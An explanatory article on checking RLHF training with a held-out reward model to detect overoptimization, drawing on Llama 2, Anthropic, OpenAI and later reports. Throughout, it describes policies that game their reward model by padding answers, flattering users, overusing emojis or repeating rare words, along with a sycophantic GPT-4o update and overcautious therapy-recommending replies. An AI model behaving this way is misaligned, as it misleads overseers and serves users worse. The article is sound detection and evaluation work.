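# Checking reward-model evaluation with a held-out reward model

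## Reward models as training signal and as measure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that answer. Language model developers use it in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive. The policy (the language model in training) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

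The same number is also a convenient measure of progress, because a team can quickly score thousands of answers and compare this week's policy with last week's. But training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates, so the number can rise while people see no improvement. Drift is a growing gap between what the primary reward model (the one used for training) scores highly and what people prefer. One safeguard against drift is a held-out reward model, which the developer trains differently from the primary one and uses only for evaluation, never to train or select the policy.

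### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from preference data. Each item consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person chose. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected this data for Llama 2, its family of open language models. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons this way. The team built the reward model from a chat model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

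A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects such numbers to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all comparisons,

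loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and at 3 points below it is 3.05. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so they have the most influence on how the scores change.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a single number per answer can account for people's choices. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's online course points out that preferences depend on context and framing, drift over time, and can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

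The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss, and the data don't determine where zero lies. Statisticians who fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly therefore have to choose a convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all the scores to sum to zero. A reward model's scores are even less constrained, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. The model could add 5 to its scores on every cooking question and subtract 3 on every coding question and fit the data equally well.

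Average scores of 2.1 from one reward model and 0.4 from another therefore don't show which of them rates the policy more highly. The gaps between scores can also differ in size, since a reward model trained on noisier choices tends to predict less lopsided ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) handles both problems by shifting every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and then rescaling them. An evaluator using two reward models can likewise measure how far each score has moved from the same starting policy on the same prompts. Another option is the win rate, the share of prompts on which one policy's answer outscores the other's. Arbitrary shifts cancel in both measures, and differences in scale don't affect the win rate either.

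### Putting the score to work

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes that answer more or less likely in future. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. It is in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets how strongly the score is reduced for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.1 and the natural logarithm, an answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under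 the starting model has 0.23 subtracted from its score.

Sources disagree on how much this KL penalty protects against a faulty reward model. Lambert calls it the main lever in practice in *Lecture 9* of the same course, and writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the accompanying textbook, that a higher penalty reduces the damage at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues found otherwise in an experiment where a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters. A policy that had moved a given distance had the same gold score whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings, so it is not settled. Some developers now omit the penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports runs without one, though it trains on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded answers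 and not on a preference score.

Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone. The developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This too moves the outputs away from those of the starting model, and the distance follows from n alone. Rank all the answers that the policy might write by score, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single random answer u is spread evenly. For the winner of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. The log ratio in the KL divergence is then log n + (n − 1) log u, and for the winner log u averages −1/n. Hence

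KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this comes to 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it comes to about 5.9 nats. (The derivation ignores ties, which lower the true figure.) Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Best-of-n can also supply training data. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the top-scoring answer to each prompt.

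A team can also use the score to choose between finished models. For example, it might train twenty versions with different settings, score their answers to the same prompts, and release the version with the highest average. This is best-of-n again, applied to whole models instead of answers, so part of the winner's lead may come from the reward model's mistakes. A reward model used to make this choice is no longer held-out, even if it wasn't used in training.

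### Why the training score cannot be the test

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, its score will on average be about 2.5 above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above. This happens because selecting for high scores favors positive errors as well as good answers. Gao and colleagues prove that, for any variances of quality and error, the expected gain in quality in this setup is the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

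Repeating the exercise on more prompts does not help, because the scores used to select the winners will still show a gain of 2.5. If a second reward model scores the same winners and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, its scores will show the correct average gain of 1.25. The case for a held-out reward model depends entirely on that condition.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Most people know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," a later wording that Lambert traces to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

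In the calculation above, quality rises with the score, but more slowly. Real training can turn out worse. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall while the training score kept rising, and independent bell-curve noise cannot produce such a fall. Training past the point where a higher reward-model score still brings a better answer is called overoptimization.

They mainly suspect distribution shift. A reward model learns from human judgements of a particular collection of answers, and its scores may not match human judgement on other kinds of answers. Training moves the policy towards those other kinds. Suppose that the longer answer is always the better one in the preference data. The reward model will learn to reward length, but it has no examples of answers that are too long. The policy then writes longer answers than any the annotators saw, and its score keeps rising.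 Gao and colleagues had seen this problem in practice, with policies that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred a short one. Lambert gives a cruder example, in which a policy keeps repeating a rare word because the reward model happens to score it highly.

Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it is not trained on answers from the current policy. They therefore gathered fresh comparisons with the latest version of Llama 2 before each new iteration (a round of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and retraining the policy). For the same reason, accuracy measured on last month's test pairs may be a poor guide to accuracy on the answers the policy writes today.

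Overoptimization resembles overfitting, but testing on new examples, the usual check for overfitting, will miss it. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy, as Lambert explains, has become better at earning the reward model's score, and it can earn that score on new prompts too. Detecting overoptimization therefore requires scoring the policy's outputs with something other than that reward model. The two problems do overlap. A reward model can overfit its preference data, which gives the policy more errors to exploit, and Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a limited sample.

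In a well-known failure of this sort, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that endorsed almost anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's post-mortem, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it. Some expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery. A second reward model trained on the same kind of ratings might well have scored the update highly too.

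### Reward models in 2026

Developers now train models on other signals as well as preference scores. The main alternative is the verifiable reward, where a program checks a mathematical answer against a known solution or runs code against tests. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards as the primary stage of its reinforcement learning, with RLHF as a separate later stage to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction. Many requests have no answer that a program could check, so developers still need a model of what people like. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the model's chat behaviour was trained mainly by RLHF, with each response's score being the average of its marks on several written criteria (a rubric).

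Many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that can write out an assessment before it gives a score. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes a mixture of fixed rules, conventional reward models and generative ones. It reports that conventional reward models are efficient and give steady scores but are easier for the policy to exploit, while generative ones are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. This is a developer's assessment of its own system, though Nvidia gives a similar reason for preferring generative reward models in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

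DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further and dropped conventional reward models entirely, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The policy itself graded answers to hard-to-check tasks, and training improved its writing and grading together. The report credits this approach with highly robust scoring. But the judge changes whenever the policy does, so a fixed judge is needed to tell whether a later version scores higher because its answers are better or because its grading is more lenient.

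## How Meta checked its reward models for Llama 2

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 contains one of the clearest published statements of the held-out check. Meta trained its chat model against its own reward models, also scored it with another reward model, and reported that the two sets of scores did not diverge. The paper describes this check in only two sentences, but its accuracy figures and several other checks on the same reward models give some idea of how much drift the held-out model could have caught.

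### Two reward models, one reward

Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two goals can conflict and a single model may struggle to learn both. In their examples, scored from 0 to 1, an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work and how organisers set them up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

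Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so Meta combined the safety score S and the helpfulness score H with a rule:

reward = S, if Meta had tagged the prompt as one that might draw an unsafe answer, or if S < 0.15

reward = H, in all other cases

Under this rule the Ponzi answer would score 0.21 on a tagged prompt. On an untagged prompt it would score 0.98, because 0.21 is above the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that fell below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all the unsafe answers, so the tags mattered a good deal. Meta then converted the combined score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores close to 0 or 1, and standardised the result to balance it properly against the KL penalty.

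Meta used both reward models to train the policy, so neither was held out. It also used the latest reward models to choose between candidate policies within each iteration, and saved human evaluation for major versions.

### Ratings on a 7-point scale

Reward models learn from comparisons, so their score for a single answer may not mean much. To test this, Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected a set of helpfulness and safety prompts and had three annotators rate each answer from 1 to 7. They found that the reward models' scores were well calibrated with these ratings overall, and concluded that they could use the scores to measure individual answers.

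This is useful evidence about ordinary answers, but weaker evidence about drift. Meta's graph shows the average reward-model score for answers at each human rating. To detect drift, we need to know how many of the highest-scoring answers people rate highly. A few mediocre answers with very high scores would barely change the average for their rating, but training pushes the policy toward such answers. Meta also doesn't say which version of the policy wrote the rated answers. If it was an early version, the test came before most of the optimization that might have caused drift.

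### The "more general" reward model

Touvron and colleagues then cite Goodhart's law and say they guarded against it by also using a "more general" reward model, trained on various open-source preference datasets. They had not yet seen its scores diverge from those of their own reward models, and they suggest that repeatedly updating their models may have helped prevent this.

Readers can't check the result from the paper. The main text and the appendix on fine-tuning give no figures for the general model, including its size, its accuracy and its scores for successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, and they don't list its training datasets. The paper also doesn't say how large a gap Meta would have counted as divergence.

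The simplest explanation is that there was little drift to find. Meta collected 14 weekly batches of new comparisons during the project and kept retraining its reward models on them. Until the fourth version, it also trained the policy only by fine-tuning it on best-of-n winners, which usually changes a policy less than reinforcement learning does.

But Meta would also have seen no divergence if both reward models made the same mistakes, and their training data gives some reason to worry about this. Meta trained its helpfulness model on all its own helpfulness comparisons plus a roughly equal amount of other data from its safety comparisons and open-source datasets. The safety model's training data included Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset and a small share of open-source helpfulness data. Meta kept the public comparisons in the training data partly because it hoped they would make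 the reward models harder to exploit.

That is a sensible reason to include them in training, but doing so makes the general model a less independent check. Meta's paper lists about 1.5 million open-source comparisons, more than a million of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. If the people who voted there tended to favor, say, confident answers over accurate ones, both reward models could have learned the same preference. The paper doesn't name the datasets used to train the general model, so we don't know how much the training data overlaps, but some overlap seems likely.

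### Would a general model have noticed?

A held-out reward model can also miss drift if it scores the policy's answers inaccurately. Touvron and colleagues tested their own reward models and three outside ones on several sets of human comparisons. The table shows the percentage of human choices each model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50.

| Model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | OpenAI summaries | Stanford preferences |
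|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 54.7 | 75.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 | 71.7 | 65.2 |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 |

The Open Assistant reward model, trained on public data, did reasonably well on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with 67.7% accuracy. On Meta's comparisons, its accuracy was only 53.8%, against 63.2% for Meta's own helpfulness model. Part of that gap arose because Meta's annotators followed Meta's guidelines and Meta's model had learned from their earlier choices. Meta's conversations were also longer, averaging 3.9 turns, while most of the public datasets in the paper contain only single exchanges.

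A rough calculation shows what this level of accuracy would mean for a drift check. Suppose that people prefer the old policy's answer to the new one's on 60% of prompts, so the new policy is clearly worse. Suppose also that a reward model agrees with people with probability a on every prompt, whichever answer they prefer. The old policy's lead over 50% then shrinks by a factor of 2a − 1:

measured win rate − 50% = (2a − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

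With a = 63.2%, the 10-point lead shrinks to 2.6 points, and a team would need about 1,400 prompts to distinguish it from a tie with 95% confidence. With a = 53.8%, it shrinks to less than 0.8 points, and the team would need about 17,000 prompts. Meta calculated its helpfulness win rates on a validation set of 584 prompts.

The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because reward models are more accurate when one answer is clearly better, and a serious regression would produce more pairs like that. It also assumes that the reward model's errors are equally likely to favor either policy. If the reward model shares the weakness that the new policy has learned to exploit, its errors will favor the new policy, and adding more prompts won't correct them.

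We can't infer from this how accurate Meta's general model was. The Open Assistant model was built on DeBERTa V3 Large, which is much smaller than any of the Llama 2 models, and Meta could easily have started from something stronger. Meta could have answered the question by adding one more row to its table. The comparison does show that a reward model can perform decently on public data but close to chance on a particular developer's answers.

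Poor accuracy can cause false alarms too. SteamSHP-XL, another public reward model, agreed with people on only 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so it preferred the rejected answer about two times in three. A team that used it to check a policy that was becoming safer might well report that the policy was getting worse. Before treating a disagreement as drift, an evaluator needs to know that the held-out model measures the same thing as the primary one.

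### GPT-4 and people as judges

Meta also compared Llama 2-Chat with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model. According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat was ahead on both helpfulness and safety after its third version. Because these reward models might favor the policy trained on them, Meta also had GPT-4 choose between the two models' answers, shown in random order. The comparison used the 584 helpfulness prompts and another 1,586 on safety.

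Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge than when Meta's reward models were, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. The smaller lead alone isn't evidence of drift. Meta's reward models may have favored Llama 2-Chat by the same amount from the start, perhaps because they had learned the same style. It would be much more worrying if the lead grew with each version under Meta's reward models but not under GPT-4.

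Human annotators rated Llama 2-Chat less favorably than GPT-4 did. Meta had three annotators compare helpfulness on each of more than 4,000 prompts. Against ChatGPT, the largest model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives it about 52%. GPT-4's win rates exclude ties, according to the caption of the paper's summary chart. Calculated the same way, the model's win rate with human annotators is 36 / (36 + 32.5), or about 53%.

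GPT-4's ratings therefore showed a clear win, while the human ratings were close to a draw. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With this many prompts, sampling error is one or two points either way on the human figure and at least four points on GPT-4's helpfulness figure. Even the larger error is too small to easily account for the gap.

But the prompts were different, which could account for some or all of it. The human evaluation used 1,917 single-turn prompts and 2,256 longer conversations, covering factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and dialogue, but no coding. The system prompt also affected the result. Meta had given ChatGPT the same one as Llama 2-Chat, a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe. When Meta repeated the human evaluation without giving ChatGPT this instruction, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and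 on single-turn prompts it rose to nearly 49%.

A change unrelated to the judge therefore moved the result about as much as the switch from GPT-4 to people did. To measure how far GPT-4's judgements differ from people's, Meta would have needed both to judge the same pairs of answers. Likewise, Meta would have needed to score the answers from the human evaluation with the general reward model to check directly whether its scores matched the annotators' judgements.

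On factual questions, Touvron and colleagues noticed cases where both models were right and annotators chose Llama 2-Chat's answer for its style. They warn that the results on these questions don't show how often either model makes things up. A held-out reward model trained on such choices could match human preferences and still be a poor measure of accuracy.

As a last check, Meta had both the old and new policies write answers for the next round of annotation, so annotators compared the two policies on new prompts without extra work.

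### What developers have reported since

It is unclear whether Meta's check became common practice. Several training reports from 2025 and 2026 discuss reward hacking, where a policy earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward, but they mostly describe other safeguards. Some developers may use held-out reward models without reporting it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model, shows that the score from a helpfulness reward model rose during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. A benchmark can reveal that a policy is exploiting its reward model when this damages a skill the benchmark tests, but a programming contest won't show that the policy has become long-winded or flattering.

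*MiniMax-M1* (2025), on another Chinese model, describes generative reward models that favored long answers. The team tried to remove this bias before training with more varied data and adversarial examples, but advance checks often failed to keep it from returning during reinforcement learning. So the team monitored the policy for signs that it was lengthening answers to raise its reward, and recalibrated the reward model as soon as they appeared. This monitoring is direct and takes little effort, but the team has to know which flaw to look for.

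Other developers change the training itself. *Command A* (2025), which covers Cohere's model for businesses, describes alternating between training on fixed preference data and RLHF, and credits this with reducing reward hacking. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes leaving RLHF until last so that the policy would spend less time optimizing a score it could exploit. Both changes may reduce drift, but neither measures how much remains.

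The closest later parallel to the Llama 2 check is another Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained two preference models. One scores each answer separately, and its scores guided reinforcement learning. The other compares two answers and predicts which one people would prefer. The team used both to calculate win rates when evaluating new versions, partly to limit reward hacking.

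The second model is held-out because its scores didn't guide reinforcement learning, but it isn't very independent of the first. Meta started both from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and trained them on the same preference data. Reading two answers side by side may correct some errors, such as inconsistent scores for similar answers, but it is less likely to correct a bias in the annotators' choices, because both models would learn that bias.

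Even before the public launch, the reward models indicated more improvement between versions than human judges did. The models scored each new version above the previous one 53.6% to 57.6% of the time, while human judges preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time.

The twelfth version was the clear failure. Its win rate on prompts from public users reached 70.7%, above the usual range of 50% to 65%, but its win rate on internal prompts fell to 43.7%. In a one-week trial with real users, a measure of active users' engagement with the product dropped by 2.9%. The team was trying to improve engagement, though it isn't the same as answer quality. The policy had also started using far more emojis.

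Nie and colleagues describe the two win rates inconsistently. In the main text, they present them as results on prompts from two sources, but the chart's caption refers to reward models trained on two sources of data. If the caption is right, a second reward model exposed drift that the first one missed. If the main text is right, changing the prompts exposed the drift, and a second reward model may not have been involved.

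The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning sign, and tries to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. But the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce the emojis, so the limit may not fully explain the improvement. The limit is also based largely on one bad version, and another developer would have to find its own limit.

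The same project shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 60.8% of annotators' choices in that month's batch of live conversations, but only 50% to 51.3% in the next three batches, which is no better than guessing. A held-out reward model that is trained once and never updated applies the same standard throughout, but it may soon be inaccurate on new conversations.

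## Following a training score and a held-out score through training

Meta reported no divergence between the training and held-out scores for Llama 2 but published no curves. A check has to follow both scores through the whole training run to show whether they are starting to separate.

During RLHF, developers usually watch the primary reward model's score and the KL divergence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper about undetected measurement failures in AI, points out that neither shows when the answers are getting worse. It also claims that developers often skip independent evaluation or run it only on the final version.

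### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts before training starts, and keep them out of the training data. They should resemble what users ask, and there should be at least several hundred. Using the same prompts throughout means that a change in the scores can't come from a change in the questions.
2. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the policy) at regular intervals, beginning with the starting model.
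3. Sample an answer to every prompt from each checkpoint. Keep the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, the same each time.
4. Score every answer with both reward models. If either reward model changes during the run, rescore the earlier answers too, or the curve will jump for reasons unrelated to the policy.
5. Convert each reward model's scores to a win rate against the starting model, counting a tie as half a win.
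6. Estimate the KL divergence from the checkpoint's answers, and plot both win rates against its square root.
7. Put a confidence interval on the gap between the two win rates.

Plotting scores against √KL makes the curves easier to read. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the reward-model score rises roughly linearly with √KL for much of training. They suggest this happens because the policy changes only slightly. Doubling a small change in the policy's probabilities roughly doubles the gain in score but quadruples the KL divergence. Win rates have to level off as they approach 100%, so it helps to plot the average scores as well.

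For the interval, let b be the share of prompts on which only the primary reward model scores the checkpoint's answer above the starting model's, and let c be the share on which only the held-out model does. Prompts on which the two models agree cancel out, so the gap is b − c. With N prompts and no ties, the 95% interval is approximately

(b − c) ± 1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / N]

The 95% interval for the gap accounts only for chance variation in which prompts the team chose. Another training run with a different random seed might drift earlier or later. About one in twenty such intervals will also miss the true gap by chance, so a gap that persists over several checkpoints is more convincing than one that appears at a single checkpoint.

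### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. A team scores five checkpoints on 1,000 prompts. All figures in the table except KL are percentages or percentage points.

| KL (nats) | Primary win rate | Held-out win rate | Only primary favors checkpoint (b) | Only held-out favors checkpoint (c) | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58 | 15 | 13 | 2 ± 3.3 |
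| 4 | 70 | 65 | 17 | 12 | 5 ± 3.3 |
| 9 | 78 | 68 | 20 | 10 | 10 ± 3.3 |
| 16 | 84 | 67 | 24 | 7 | 17 ± 3.3 |
| 25 | 89 | 61 | 32 | 4 | 28 ± 3.3 |

At KL 16, for example, the gap is 0.24 − 0.07 = 0.17. The expression under the square root is (0.31 − 0.0289) / 1,000. Its root is 0.0168, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.3 percentage points.

The gap is clearly above zero from KL 4 onwards, but that alone doesn't show drift. A held-out model that makes more random mistakes pulls every win rate towards 50%, as in the calculation for Llama 2, so the gap will widen as the policy improves even if nothing is wrong. At KL 1, the held-out model's win rate is 8 points above 50%, which is 80% of the primary model's 10-point lead. If noise were the whole explanation, that ratio should stay near 80%, and the held-out win rate at KL 25 would be about 81%. The actual win rate is 61%, and the ratio has fallen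 to 28%.

The team should also test whether the held-out win rate really fell between KL 9 and KL 25. The same formula works if b and c count the prompts on which the held-out model's verdict changed between the two checkpoints. Suppose 10% of prompts changed from a loss to a win and 17% from a win to a loss. The change is −7 ± 3.2 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point drop between KL 9 and KL 16 is too small to distinguish from chance.

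The team shouldn't routinely release the checkpoint with the highest held-out win rate, because that uses the held-out model to help select the policy. Choosing among five checkpoints this way once does little harm, but doing so for dozens of runs would be harmful. It is safer to use the curves to decide which checkpoints people should compare, in this case KL 9 and KL 25.

### Four patterns

When both scores rise and the ratio of their leads stays roughly steady, the policy is probably improving. This evidence is stronger if the two reward models make different mistakes.

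A held-out score that levels off while the primary score keeps rising is harder to interpret. Training may have stopped improving the answers, or the answers may have become too good for the held-out model to tell apart. Bai and colleagues found that their final preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) was less accurate on better answers. It predicted 74% of choices between answers from their early models, 70% when the answers came from best-of-n sampling, and 67% when they came from policies trained with RLHF. To find out which explanation applies, a team can ask people to compare answers from the start of the plateau with the latest ones. If people clearly prefer the latest answers, the held-out model is failing to detect the improvement.

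If the held-out score falls while the primary score rises, the answers have changed in a way that the two reward models score differently. The most informative answers to read are those that the primary model scores much higher than the starting model's answers and the held-out model scores much lower. They may share an obvious feature, such as padding, flattery or a repeated template.

The check can't detect when both scores rise but people like the answers less. The curves look the same as in a successful run, so only fresh human judgements can reveal the problem.

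### What a biased judge can and cannot do to the curve

An obvious objection to the check is that the held-out model is biased too, so its curve may be no more trustworthy than the primary model's. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, offer a partial answer. They scored a policy throughout training with two language-model judges, the one that supplied the reward and a stronger one, and the stronger judge's score peaked and then fell while the training judge's kept rising. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce this. The reasoning is easiest to follow with average scores. At time t in training,

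measured score(t) = true quality(t) + bias(t)

The change in a judge's score between two checkpoints is the change in quality plus the change in bias. If a judge always scores this policy 5 points too high, the whole curve is 5 points too high but still rises and falls with quality. For this reason, Yang and colleagues interpret only the way their two judges' curves separate, not the size of the gap between them. This argument holds only approximately for win rates, because the same bias moves a win rate near 50% more than one near 100%.

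The exception, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is a bias that changes with the policy. This can happen even if the held-out model stays the same. Suppose the held-out model deducts 0.5 from any answer containing a bulleted list, while people don't mind lists. If lists appear in 10% of answers at first and 70% later, the average bias goes from −0.05 to −0.35. If quality rose by 0.2 over the same period, the average held-out score would still fall by 0.1. If the held-out model added 0.5 for lists instead, quality could fall by 0.2 while the score rose by 0.1.

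So a falling held-out curve rules out a constant bias but not a growing one. Yang and colleagues looked for further evidence in the policy's outputs and in the criteria on which their judges disagreed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts in both. A team that suspects a particular feature can also rescore only the answers without it. In the example, if the curve still fell among answers without lists, the fall would need another explanation.

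### Anthropic's split-data experiment

Bai and colleagues ran an early controlled version of the check in 2022. They considered human comparisons of successive snapshots the rigorous test, but these are slow and expensive. Instead, they adapted an idea from ordinary machine learning, splitting their preference data in half and training a separate preference model on each half. One model supplied the reward in training, and the other only scored the results.

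They did this at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, all seven policies trained against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. In the other, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size. They scored every policy throughout training with held-out preference models of all seven sizes, which gave 49 combinations of policy and evaluator in each set. To make the scores comparable, they subtracted each preference model's average score on a separate set of several thousand samples.

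In every case, the two scores agreed closely at first, but later the held-out model gave lower scores than the training model. With the largest models, the scores separated after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues concluded that the preference model used for training had become overconfident about the policy, and that preference models are easier to exploit at higher scores. They attributed this to a lack of preference data on such high-scoring answers.

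They also concluded that larger preference models are more robust. Policies trained against smaller ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model. After 200,000 samples, larger held-out models also showed bigger differences between small and large policies. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting the average centres a model's scores but doesn't change their spread. Larger models may separate the policies better, or their scores may just be more spread out.

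Training each model on half the comparisons lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point at most, according to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data. The more serious problem is that both models learned from the same pool of annotators, working to the same instructions, and had been through the same kind of pretraining, including a round on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The experiment can therefore expose mistakes that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but it is much less likely to expose a preference that runs through the whole dataset. Bai and colleagues warn that it isn't conclusive, because the two models may fail in correlated ways.

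The experiment also limited answers to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, compared with 128 tokens elsewhere in the project. This left almost no room for answers to become long-winded, which is one of the most common forms of drift.

The same paper also reports a mismatch that the split-data test could miss. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of later policies found large improvements, but their ratings didn't match the preference models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the change in the kind of answers the models had to score. They don't report whether a held-out preference model would have come closer to the human ratings.

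Earlier in the project, many policies had begun giving exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team found a likely cause by scoring two types of prompt separately. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the policy's scores were near the top of the range seen in the preference data, while on ordinary requests they were well within it. The team concluded that it had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. An average over all prompts would have hidden this difference, so it makes sense to plot separate curves for each type of prompt.

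### A reward model in place of people

Anthropic's experiment shows the scores of two reward models diverging, but it can't show which score is closer to the truth. Later in 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment in which a "gold" reward model defined the true score, so they could measure it for as many answers as they liked.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher score as the better one. They trained primary reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest to measure how well the models had learned. The primary models were smaller, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that people's preferences are too complex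 for any reward model to capture fully, and that a small primary model similarly can't fully capture the preferences of a large gold model.

They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each primary model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. For best-of-n they avoided drawing fresh answers for every value of n. Suppose that a team draws N answers to a prompt once and ranks them by primary score. The answer in place i from the bottom wins a random group of n only if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The probability of this is

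C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 4 and n = 2, the probabilities from bottom to top are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected result for every n up to N from a single batch of answers. A developer checking best-of-n with a held-out model can use the same method.

Writing d for √KL and R for the average gold score relative to the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit well:

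best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α measures how much gold score each unit of d adds at first, and β measures how quickly that gain shrinks. Their values depend on the method and the primary reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning is unreliable very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

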